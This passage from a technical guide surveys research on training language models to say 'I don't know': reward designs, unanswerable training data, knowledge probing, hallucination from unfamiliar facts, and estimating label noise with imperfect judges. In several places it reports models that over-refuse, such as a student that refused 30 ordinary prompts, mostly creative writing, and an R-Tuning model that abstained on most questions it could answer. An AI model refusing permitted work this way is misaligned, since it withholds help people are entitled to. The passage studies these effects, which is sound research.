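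The change avoids the collapse, but the formula implies that it also rewards some guessing. Suppose the student's chance of being right on a question, if it answers, is fixed at $p$. When $p\ge c$, $J$ is highest if the student always answers, so the threshold is the same as before. When $p<c$, $J$ is highest if it answers a share $(1-c)/(1-p)$ of the time. With $c=0.8$ and $p=0.2$, that is a quarter of attempts.

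The results look consistent with this. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B at five levels of caution. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, errors fell from 79.1% at the lowest level to 8.9% at the highest, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. But the most cautious model solved at most 17.8% of the problems, so at most two thirds of the answers it gave were correct. With a score of $c=0.8$, answering should be worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

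### Unanswerable mathematics

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, can almost eliminate abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect and tested a remedy in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number or replacing it with something vague. They then trained four small models with reinforcement learning, on ordinary problems alone or with 10% of them replaced by unanswerable versions.

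The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after each kind of training. UMWP contains unanswerable word problems written by people, and SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

| Test | Ordinary problems only | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| UMWP, abstention | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| SelfAware, abstention | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| New unanswerable problems of the same kind, abstention | 0.01 | 0.73 |
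| GSM8K (school mathematics), accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AMC23 (40 competition problems), accuracy | 0.55 | 0.47 |

A modest number of examples clearly changed the model's behavior, with a fairly small drop in accuracy. The examples worked even though some were wrong. In a hand check of o3-mini's output, about 87% of the altered problems were correct, and some of the rest presumably still had an answer.

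The best proportion depended on the model. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model abstained on only 4% of UMWP after training with 10%, and needed 30% to abstain reliably. For Qwen2.5-7B, raising the proportion to 50% increased average abstention on the unanswerable tests to about 0.95 but reduced average accuracy on the answerable ones from about 0.55 to 0.45. The 22% used for FinRAG-12B falls within this range, but the studies' tasks and training methods differ too much for either to confirm the other's number.

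Unlike Wang's reward, this one gave abstaining a score of 1 on an unanswerable problem and 0 on an answerable one, however hard it was. Suppose a problem has a 30% chance of being unanswerable and the student has a 10% chance of solving it. Abstaining then has an expected score of 0.3 and answering 0.1, so the reward favors abstaining even though the problem probably has a solution. This could explain some of the lost accuracy, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the lost answers became abstentions rather than errors.

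They interpret the result on SelfAware as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The test is too weak to show that, because it contained only unanswerable questions. A model that had learned to abstain on everything except mathematics would have scored 1.00.

Shi and colleagues added the sentence "If you don't know the answer, reply with I don't know", with the reply in a fixed format, to every question in the synthetic set, but they don't make clear whether they also added it to the ordinary training problems. If they didn't, the student could have learned the shortcut of abstaining whenever the sentence appeared.

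### When the prompt changes

Wang and colleagues tested whether abstention depends on an instruction in the prompt. Half of their training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

This is surprising, because the uninstructed half of the training prompts should have prepared the model for this test. The reason may be that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces sometimes. If the model never said "I don't know" without the instruction, it was never rewarded for doing so, and only the instructed half taught it to abstain. Supervised targets would avoid this problem because the developer supplies the abstention. But this explanation is a guess, because Wang and colleagues give few details of the experiment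 and don't report how often the model abstained in each half of the training data.

Training on written targets doesn't guarantee stable behavior either. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on targets that depended on a confidence threshold in the prompt. The model didn't follow new thresholds consistently, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. In Moon's tests, models without this training also responded to the option of abstaining rather than to the stated threshold. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them more cautious, but their average abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

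Models that choose an "Unknown" option may not be responding to its meaning. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes tests in which adding this option increased abstention, and replacing the word "Unknown" with "Cerulean" did not change the rate.

Arora and colleagues tried to control a model's caution with written instructions. Each training prompt ended with one of five sentences, ranging from an instruction to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer ($c=0$) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" ($c=0.8$). The value of $c$ was used only in the training objective and didn't appear in the prompt. They trained the model only on mathematics, then tested it on 8,220 questions from *AbstentionBench*, covering subjects such as history and medicine. The F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 with one of the more optimistic sentences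 to 0.677 with the most careful one. A comparable Qwen model without this training scored 0.590.

Unlike SelfAware, this test includes answerable questions, so it's better evidence that abstention can transfer from one subject to another. But the gain is less impressive than it looks, because about 45% of the questions were unanswerable, and a model that abstained on every question would score roughly 0.62 on the pooled set. This comparison is approximate, since the published figures are averages over 20 datasets. The prompts also kept the training format word for word, including the offer to say "I don't know", so the experiment doesn't test whether abstention transfers to a different prompt.

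In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) put a threshold $\tau$ in the prompt. A correct answer scored $1-\tau$, an error scored $-\tau$ and abstaining scored 0, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being correct was above $\tau$. They trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it with 0.65 and 0.85. None of the reinforcement learning variations they tried produced a consistent gain.

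A separate model that decided whether to release each answer worked better than a filter based on the original model's confidence. On TriviaQA, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on questions from another dataset, it still scored lower than always abstaining would have.

Most of these experiments had no source passages, and the students often had to judge their own knowledge instead. They are therefore an imperfect guide to open-book training, where the student can compare the question with the text. FinRAG-12B is closer to that setting, but Katerenchuk and colleagues used the same prompt in training and in use, so their results don't show whether the model would abstain without the instruction. For now, it is safest to keep the training instruction in the deployed prompt, as Wang and colleagues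 recommend. Developers who expect the prompt to change should also test the student with the instruction reworded and with it removed, using both answerable and unanswerable questions each time.

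## A source that does not say and a model that does not know

"I don't know" can be the right answer because the passages lack a fact or because the student model can't recall it. These conditions are independent, so there are four cases. The right response in each case depends on whether the student may use only the passages or also facts it can recall.

| Are the passages sufficient? | Does the student know the answer? | "Use only the sources" | "Use anything you know" |
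|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer and cite | Answer and cite |
| Yes | No | Answer and cite | Answer and cite |
| No | Yes | I don't know | Answer from memory, with no citation |
| No | No | I don't know | I don't know |

The rules give different targets only when the student can answer a question from memory that the passages don't answer. For example, the record that pairs "Who painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling?" with the three ferry passages has the target "I don't know". That target is correct if the student may use only the passages. If it may also use its memory, the target should be "Michelangelo", and the record trains it to say "I don't know" when it can answer. This case is common, since the leading models of 2024 often answered correctly from memory when the passages were insufficient.

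The prompt should state which rule the developer intended, because the question, passages and target don't show it. If a dataset mixes the rules and its prompts don't state which one applies, the student gets contradictory targets.

The table also leaves out cases where the student's memory and the source disagree. Under the sources-only rule, the student should follow the source even when the source is wrong. The other rule covers these cases only if the developer adds an instruction about which to trust.

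### Facts the student never learned

In closed-book training, the student answers from its weights, without the passage. Passage [1] supports the target "140", but training makes that answer more probable even if the student's earlier training data never mentioned the ferry. In that case, nothing in its weights connects the question to that number. The student may memorise the pair after many repetitions, but until then it most easily learns to answer such questions with a plausible number.

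By 2023 several researchers had argued that such training teaches a model to hallucinate, or state false things as fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on a version of Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts and took the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones from each. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

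They then trained the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Training on unknown facts did little harm if it stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes over the data, but did a great deal of harm after 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything. They tested a model trained only on unknown facts on separate questions whose answers it had reliably known before this training. It scored 95.6% at the early stop and 55.8% after 50 passes.

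A simple equation fitted the overall test accuracy well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts, respectively, that the model has already learned to reproduce. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the training data, which Gekhman and colleagues took as a sign that the model had learned to give ungrounded answers more generally.

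They also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model. With early stopping, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of all questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and correct ones fell from 43% to about 36%. Accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

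### Guessing or forgetting

A student model might get worse because it has learned to guess or because new facts have damaged its knowledge of old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue mainly for the second explanation. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had reliably known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when they left the unknown facts out.

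Kaplan and colleagues then trained models on invented facts and varied the names. Learning that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same about "Loc_fcfb42" did not, and even a million facts about such random codes caused almost no forgetting. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have overlapping internal representations. If the models had just learned to answer regardless of what they knew, the form of the name shouldn't have mattered.

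This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't rule out guessing. All the test questions were about facts the model had known, and a student that guesses only when it doesn't know would still get them right. Random codes also look nothing like names, so the student could have learned to guess only when asked for a code.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a mechanism that fits both accounts. They invented people, taught a model some of their details, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as university and degree subject. When every fine-tuning fact about one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Its attention weights on the person's name also fell. A model that makes little use of the name can still guess a plausible degree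 subject from the wording of the question.

The harm was greater when all the facts of one type were new to the student than when some were already known. Data generated from a company's private documents may well be the more harmful kind, since the student is unlikely to know the capacity of any of the company's ferries. Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

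The strongest evidence for guessing is a controlled experiment in *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026). It used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and longer answers, split into individual claims. A stronger model wrote five questions about each claim, and the Qwen model answered each question twice without seeing the source. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. The researchers then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same numbers of answers (1,777) and refusals (302), changing only the share of factual claims the Qwen model knew.

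| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Claims supported in the other biographies | Claims supported in a broader test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

Although each set contained 302 refusals, the students trained partly or wholly on unknown claims almost never refused to write a biography, which forgetting alone doesn't easily explain. Reducing the share of known claims from 100% to 50% did nearly all the damage, so removing only some of the unknown claims may not help much. But the three sets also differed in answer length, from an average of 16.5 claims in the fully known set to 12.6 in the fully unknown one, and the experiment covers only one model.

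Both effects are probably real, and they call for different remedies. If a developer wants to teach the facts themselves, as the Pleias team did with telecom standards, Kaplan and colleagues offer a method called self-distillation. They trained the student for one pass on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then trained the student on everything, minimising

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

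where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures how far the student's output probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's, and $\lambda$ was 1. The fall in accuracy on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the student learned nearly as many new ones. If the developer wants only the answer format, training just the attention layers worked well. The student then learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones, compared with 78.0% after ordinary training.

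Neither remedy teaches a student to abstain on facts it lacks. For that, the developer needs to find out which facts those are.

### Knowledge probing

Meta used a method called knowledge probing for Llama 3 in 2024, on the principle that fine-tuning should teach a model to recognise what it knows instead of adding facts. Llama 3 served as generator, student and judge:

1. The developers took a snippet of text from the model's pretraining data.
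2. Llama 3 wrote a factual question about the snippet.
3. Llama 3 answered the question several times.
4. Llama 3 judged whether each answer was correct, using the snippet as the reference.
5. It also judged whether each answer was informative.
6. Where the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became the training target.

Suppose the snippet is passage [1] and the answers to the passenger question are 85, 200 and 120. All three are informative and wrong, so the target becomes "I don't know". The informativeness check excludes evasive replies such as "It depends on the ferry", which are not the overconfident behavior the developers wanted to correct.

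The snippet in step 4 can be wrong. If a misprint gives the capacity as 410, the judge will reject the correct answer, 140, and the student will learn to say it doesn't know a fact that it does know. Meta added a limited amount of labelled data for sensitive topics where false statements are common. Questions that aren't self-contained cause a similar error, because the student can't reliably answer them without the snippet.

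Taking snippets from the pretraining data also means the student has at least seen the facts. With private documents, almost every question would end in a refusal. That might suit a student that will work without the documents, but the developer must not put the passage back into those records, because "I don't know" is wrong under either rule when passage [1] is in the prompt.

R-Tuning is a similar method that starts with existing questions and answers instead of snippets. It finds the questions the student gets wrong and changes their targets to "I don't know". Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, sample ten answers to each open-ended question and change the target if accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. Because such training tends to make students too cautious, they then weight each "I don't know" example $x$ according to

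$$I(x) = g(x)\cdot\left(\bar g_{\text{unknown}} - \bar g_{\text{known}}\right)$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient, which determines how training on $x$ would change the weights. The two averages are the gradients for teaching "I don't know" on unknown and on known questions. An example gets a high weight if it promotes abstention on unknown questions without promoting it as much on known ones. Zhu and colleagues report better overall results than earlier methods of this kind.

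A long answer may contain ten facts the student model knows and two it doesn't, and refusing the whole question would discard the ten known facts. Recall Rewrite, the main method in *Stick to What You Know*, removes the unknown claims, keeps the rest, and writes a refusal only when too little remains. In the full experiment, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%.

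The student also refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and gave about half as many supported claims in total. The biographies it wrote still contained about ten supported claims each, though they were presumably about better-known people. Some refusals were unrelated to missing facts. In an instruction-following test, the student refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

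### When passages return to the prompt

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested how training based on what a student model remembers carries over when the model is given passages. Without extra training, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 2.7% of factual questions with no passages and on 36.3% with ten irrelevant ones. The irrelevant passages made it abstain even on questions it could have answered without them.

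The researchers then fine-tuned the model in several ways. In the table, a response counts as right if the model answers correctly or abstains on a question whose answer it didn't know. This scoring matches the "use anything you know" rule.

| Training | Ten irrelevant passages: abstained | Ten irrelevant passages: right | One useful passage, nine irrelevant: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 29.0% | 0% |
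| R-Tuning | 71.7% | 45.7% | 7.0% |
| Irrelevant passages, "I don't know" if unknown | 42.3% | 62.0% | 23.0% |
| Useful passages, always an answer | 0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Irrelevant passages as above, plus mixed passages with an answer | 6.0% | 46.0% | 0% |

Under the sources-only rule, a student given ten irrelevant passages should always abstain, and the R-Tuning student comes closest to doing so. Under the other rule, the student trained on irrelevant passages is clearly best, and R-Tuning has a serious fault, because its student abstained on 67.8% of the questions whose answers it knew. Zhou and colleagues call this over-refusal, but it isn't over-refusal in the sense used here, because the passages were insufficient to answer the questions.

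When the prompt contains a useful passage, both rules require an answer, but the student trained on irrelevant passages abstained on 23% of the questions. None of its training records contained a useful passage, so it had learned to rely on its stored knowledge and ignore the text. Adding records with useful passages fixed this, but the student then abstained on only 6% of questions when every passage was irrelevant.

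Zhou and colleagues did better by also comparing the student's uncertainty with and without the passages. If the student was confident on its own, the system could use that answer and ignore the irrelevant text. With ten irrelevant passages, this raised the best student's share of right responses from 62.0% to 72.9%. A developer who wants the sources-only rule needs none of this and can label the records by whether the passages are sufficient.

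### Errors that look like knowledge

A student model may not learn to abstain even from accurate labels, because some wrong answers come from real knowledge. For example, a model may have read many texts that mention both Barack Obama and Chicago. That association can lead it to answer "Chicago" when asked where Obama taught law, which is correct, and also when asked where he was born, which is wrong because he was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* calls these errors associated hallucinations and distinguishes them from unassociated ones, in which the model has learned little about the person and produces a city anyway. The researchers told the two apart by blocking the model's attention to the person's name and measuring how much the output changed.

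They then trained two versions of Llama 3 8B to refuse, one on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations and the other on 1,000 associated ones. They also trained each version on 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly, leaving those answers unchanged.

| Training examples for refusal | Refused, unassociated | Refused, associated | Refused, previously correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated hallucinations | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
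| Associated hallucinations | 23.5% | 33% | not reported |

The version trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 28% of the questions that had produced associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it could not tell the two apart. The researchers attribute this to the very similar hidden states that associated errors and correct answers produce. Training on labels from knowledge probing still requires the student to separate them.

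Associated hallucinations made up only 16% of the errors in the dataset, but they accounted for 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects, compared with 1% for the least popular. Since people tend to ask about popular subjects, these errors could be more common in real use than in the dataset.

### Training a model to check its own answers

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) tried to make the student's decision more selective with a method called VeriFY. Each training record begins with the student's answer to a question. As a check, a stronger model writes a second question that tests the same fact from another angle. The student answers that question separately, then answers the original again with the check in view. If its two answers to the original question agree, the record ends with the answer. Otherwise, it ends with an abstention.

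Ordinary training on these records would also teach the student model the wrong answers in them. In their better versions, Altinisik and colleagues keep the wrong answers in the text but exclude them from the training loss, so the student learns what to do after a mistake without learning to make it.

The table shows the percentage of trivia questions each model answered correctly and incorrectly. Self-consistency needs no training. The model answers several times and abstains if the answers disagree.

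| Method | Gemma 2 9B: correct / wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 77.0 / 22.0 | 67.1 / 32.2 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 / 6.9 | 52.9 / 7.9 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0 / 11.3 | 54.9 / 6.9 |
| VeriFY | 74.7 / 10.0 | 61.1 / 10.5 |

VeriFY kept more correct answers than knowledge probing, but also more wrong ones. For both models, it gave about three extra correct answers for each extra wrong one, so knowledge probing is better where one error does more harm than three or four correct answers do good. For Gemma, self-consistency did almost as well without any training, but the model has to generate several answers to every question.

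Altinisik and colleagues kept a record only if the first answer was correct and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second disagreed. They discarded the record if the student gave the same wrong answer, such as "Chicago", both times. VeriFY therefore has no training examples of abstaining on stable errors, and associated hallucinations may often be stable errors. Knowledge probing does include such examples, although the refusal experiment suggests that the student will learn little from them.

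The Qatar Computing Research Institute, which developed VeriFY, has adopted self-verification in its Arabic language model, Fanar. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report in *Fanar 2.0* that self-verification records replaced knowledge probing, the method used to reduce hallucination in the first Fanar. The new model also has 27 billion parameters instead of 9 billion and a different starting model, so its better test scores can't be credited to the change in method.

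### Labels for one student at one time

An "I don't know" label based on passages depends only on the question and those passages, so any student model can train on it. A label from probing records what one particular model failed to recall, so it may not suit another. For example, a larger model may recall the capacity of a real ferry when a small one can't. Training the larger model on the small model's refusal would then teach it to withhold a correct answer, and training the small model on the larger model's answer would teach it to state a fact it lacks.

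Altinisik and colleagues tested this by training models on one another's VeriFY records. The table shows the share of all questions on which each student correctly abstained.

| Student | Its own records | Records from the same family | Records from the other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.6% | 3.1% (from 9B) | 3.4% (from Qwen2.5 3B) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.8% | 10.2% (from 2B) | 1.3% (from Qwen2.5 7B) |
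| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.9% | 12.3% (from 7B) | 4.0% (from Gemma 2 2B) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0% | 17.8% (from 3B) | 0.3% (from Gemma 2 9B) |

Students trained on records from the other model family barely learned to abstain, even when the two models were similar in size. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that each family represents uncertainty differently internally. They recommend records from the same family or from a more capable model, but their results don't support using a more capable model. Within each family, the smaller student did much worse with the larger model's records than with its own, while the larger student did nearly as well with the smaller model's records as with its own.

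A label can also become outdated for the same student. Pretraining on more text may add the missing fact, while fine-tuning may make the student worse at recalling facts it used to get right, as in the PaLM 2 experiment. The developer should therefore probe the exact version that will receive the training, after any earlier stages.

The result also depends on whether the model can reason before it answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts tested when they answered directly, but only 11–12% when they could reason first. Most of GPT-5.2's errors were on facts it had stored but couldn't retrieve. If a developer probes a student without reasoning but deploys it with reasoning, many of the "I don't know" targets will be for questions it could have answered. The probe should use the same reasoning setting as the finished system.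 For a new student, the developer can keep the snippets, questions and reference answers, and repeat only the sampling and judging.

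## Errors in the data and how they are measured

An "I don't know" label can become wrong when the student model changes. Many other labels are wrong from the start because the generator misinterpreted a passage, added information from its training data or missed an answer. Label noise is the share of records whose target answer, citation or abstention is wrong. A dataset can also be flawed even if every record is correct, for example if no answer cites more than one passage.

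### What each error can teach the student

The table shows eight errors as applied to the ferry passages with their original numbers. The first five affect single records, and the last three affect a whole dataset. "Inferred" means the effect is plausible given how training works, but evidence from a trained student is lacking.

| Error | Ferry example | What the student may learn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
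| Wrong answer | 210 passengers for the Halvik ferry | To take a number from a similar passage | Inferred for open-book training |
| Unsupported claim | "140, more than any other ferry on the fjord" | To add details that the passages lack | Measured in conversations |
| Wrong citation | "140 [3]" | To attach a number without checking the passage | Inferred |
| False abstention | "I don't know", with [1] in the prompt | To over-refuse | Inferred |
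| Missed abstention | An invented price for the battery conversion | To answer from insufficient passages | Partly measured |
| Uniform wording | Every abstention has the same form | To react to the form of the prompt | Measured in small models |
| Missing question types | No questions with a false premise | To mishandle such questions | Mostly inferred |
| One citation per answer | No answer combines [1] and [2] | To stop after finding one source | Inferred |

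The evidence on unsupported claims comes from *FaithDial* (2022), which repaired a dataset of conversations about Wikipedia passages. The original replies sometimes added opinions or facts that the passages didn't contain. *FaithDial*'s annotators rewrote the faulty replies and added admissions of ignorance where necessary. According to earlier research described in the paper, GPT-2 trained on the original conversations amplified the problem by around 20%. GPT-2 is a very old model, so this figure is only a rough guide to how a current student model would behave.

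The best evidence on missed abstentions comes from the Mistral experiment described earlier, in which models trained on hundreds of records with this error almost stopped abstaining. The experiment can't show how much of the change those records caused.

Uniform training examples can teach a cruder rule than the developer intended. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) describes adding refusal examples in a multiple-choice format to the training data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model learned to choose the abstention option whenever one was offered, even if the question was answerable. On questions without that option, the fine-tuned versions were as accurate as the reference model, so an ordinary test would have missed the fault.

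There is much less evidence on false abstentions. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), little research has explored how abstention develops from training data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. In their closed-book experiments, a student's responses to unfamiliar questions tended to mirror the targets of the unfamiliar examples in its training data. This fits the earlier concern that a generator's wrong abstentions on difficult questions could teach the student to abstain on them too.

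### How a 3% error rate becomes 10.7%

Suppose a dataset has 80,000 answerable and 20,000 unanswerable records, and the generator abstains on 3% of the answerable records and all of the unanswerable ones. This produces 2,400 false abstentions and 20,000 correct ones, so 10.7% of the 22,400 abstention targets are false.

With $A$ answerable and $U$ unanswerable records, the general formula is

$$\text{false share of abstentions} = \frac{xA}{xA + yU}$$

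where $x$ is the share of answerable records on which the generator abstains and $y$ is the share of unanswerable ones. The next table keeps $y$ at 100%.

| Unanswerable share of the data | $x$ = 1% | $x$ = 3% | $x$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.0% | 36.3% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 10.7% | 28.6% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 9.1% |

The top row is the most worrying, because an ordinary pipeline produces few unanswerable questions. If a developer keeps everything the generator writes, only 5% of the questions are unanswerable, and the generator wrongly abstains 3% of the time, more than a third of the abstention targets will be false.

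The generator can also miss unanswerable questions. If it abstains on only 80% of them in the original example, the share of abstentions that are false rises to 13.0%. It gives definite answers to the other 4,000 unanswerable questions, and these make up 4.9% of all definite answers in the dataset.

A developer who has removed gold passages on purpose already knows which records should be unanswerable. So when the generator abstains on an answerable question, it is safer to set that question aside than to use it as an abstention example. Some of these questions may have a real fault, and a second model or a person can check them later.

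Kirouane and Petrocheilos did use such questions in their Greek dataset. Of its 40,000 records, 30,903 have answers and the other 9,097 are abstentions. About 20% of the records were built from hard negatives alone. If that is exactly 8,000 records, the generator produced the other 1,097 abstentions even though it had the gold passage. Those 1,097 would be 12% of the abstention targets, and any of them would be false if the passage did answer the question.

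### The Greek audit

Kirouane and Petrocheilos audited the finished Greek records with a judge, which rated 95.2% of the answers as faithful to their passages. If those ratings are accurate and the figure applies to the whole set, nearly 1,500 answers contain something their passages don't support.

The audit found only 3 wrong citations among the 30,903 answers. Such a low count is easy to achieve because the citation just records where the gold passage was placed, so the count mostly checks whether the records were assembled correctly. It also gives little information about records where a distractor supports the answer equally well.

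The judge marked 20.4% of the abstention labels as wrong, compared with 23.5% in the control set. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate the real noise at about 5%, but they don't give a calculation or the size of either sample.

The audit also found three dataset-wide faults that checking individual records would not reveal. Every answer cites exactly one passage, the abstentions use only two fixed phrases, and 8.7% of the answers are extremely short.

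The student still abstained too rarely. Training raised its abstention rate from 1.2% to 30.5% on unanswerable test questions and from 0.4% to 3.4% on answerable ones. The noisy labels may have contributed, and so may the small share of abstention examples, which made up less than 4% of the full training mixture. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

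A judge that flags 20% of labels hasn't shown that 20% are wrong. Let $\pi$ be the true share of wrong labels, $t$ the share of wrong labels that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of correct labels that it flags by mistake. The total share it flags is

$$p = t\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way, using sensitivity for $t$ and specificity for $1-f$.

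To use this correction, a developer has to test the judge on cases with known labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a classifier that decided whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. The classifier found 61 of 70 similar pairs, so $t$ is 0.871, and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so $f$ is 0.032. If it flagged 10% of a large set, the corrected estimate would be $(0.10-0.032)/(0.871-0.032)$, or about 8.1%.

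In the Greek audit, $p$ is 0.204 and the control set gives 0.235 for $f$. The correction is therefore

$$\hat\pi = \frac{0.204-0.235}{t-0.235} = \frac{-0.031}{t-0.235}$$

This estimated error rate is negative for any judge that flags wrong labels more often than correct ones. Because an error rate cannot be negative, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets the estimate to zero. The two published figures therefore give an estimate of zero, not 5%. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the judge caught 90% of them, it should have flagged about 27%.

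The best single estimate of the noise is zero, but sampling error could hide some. If each sample had about 200 records, the 3.1-point difference would have a 95% margin of about 8 points, so the real data could have up to 5 points more flags than the control. This may be where "near 5%" comes from, but that is a guess. The upper limit on extra flags would be about 8 points with samples of 100 and half a point with samples of 1,000. Converting 5 extra points of flags into wrong labels would raise the limit to at least 6.5%, because the denominator is at most 0.765, even with a perfect $t$.

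A larger concern is that some control records may still have contained an answer. If 10% of them did, and the judge caught 90% of those, the real $f$ would be 0.161, and the estimated share of wrong Greek labels from the same audit figures would be 5.8%. If 20% did, the estimate would be 16.3%.

The same method produced the control records and most of the real abstentions, so this fault may be equally common in both. If so, it would raise both percentages by the same amount and cancel out when the developer subtracts one from the other. The comparison is good evidence that the real data isn't much noisier than the control, but it can't show that either is clean.

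The developer could estimate the missing $t$ with a second control set, made by putting the gold passage back into some abstention records. This should make "I don't know" wrong in those records, and the developer could then count how many the judge flags. The estimate might be slightly too high, because the gold passage may be easier to spot than a brochure that mentions the answer in passing.

The correction is unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator $t - f$ is then small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes this problem. If $t$ is 0.50 and $f$ is 0.40, one extra percentage point of flags changes the estimate by ten points. The paper also warns that reusing the measured rates on other data assumes the judge behaves the same way there. A judge tested on short Wikipedia passages may have very different error rates on banking documents.

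A judge flagging no errors is also weak evidence that the data has none. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, a judge reported a 0% failure rate although it recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that such a result can't put an upper limit on the true failure rate without independent human labels. If a judge is known to catch 20% of errors ($t$ = 20%) and flags none of 1,000 records, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%, but measuring $t$ requires someone to check records by hand.

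For a one-off audit, it may be simpler to have people read some flagged records and some unflagged ones. Suppose a judge flags 20.4% of the labels. People then find that 12 of 50 flagged labels and 1 of 50 unflagged ones are really wrong. The estimate is

$$0.204\times\frac{12}{50}+0.796\times\frac{1}{50}\approx 6.5\%$$

In the unflagged sample, one error in 50 accounts for about a quarter of this estimate, so a larger unflagged sample would make the estimate much more precise.

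### What filters remove

Developers usually delete the records that a judge flags, which changes the mix of questions. Suppose 800 of 1,000 valid records are easy and 200 are hard. If the judge approves 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, 840 records remain, and the share of hard ones falls from 20% to 9.5%. All the remaining records are valid, so checking them for errors would not reveal this change.

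In *ScIRGen*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured how many valid answers are lost when generated questions and answers about earth science are filtered. People judged 86% of the unfiltered answers valid. Filtering with GPT-4 raised this to 89% but kept only 49% of the valid answers. At these rates, the filter would remove about 9 of the 14 invalid answers and 44 of the 86 valid ones in every 100.

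Their own filter did much better. It measures how much the passage $d$ raises a model's probability of giving the answer $a$ to the question $q$:

$$\Delta = P(a\mid q,d)-P(a\mid q)$$

The filter keeps a record if $\Delta$ is above zero. Filtering raised the share of valid answers to 95% and kept 71% of the valid answers. The filter may still be unreliable on famous facts, because a passage can hardly raise the probability of an answer if that probability is already high without it.

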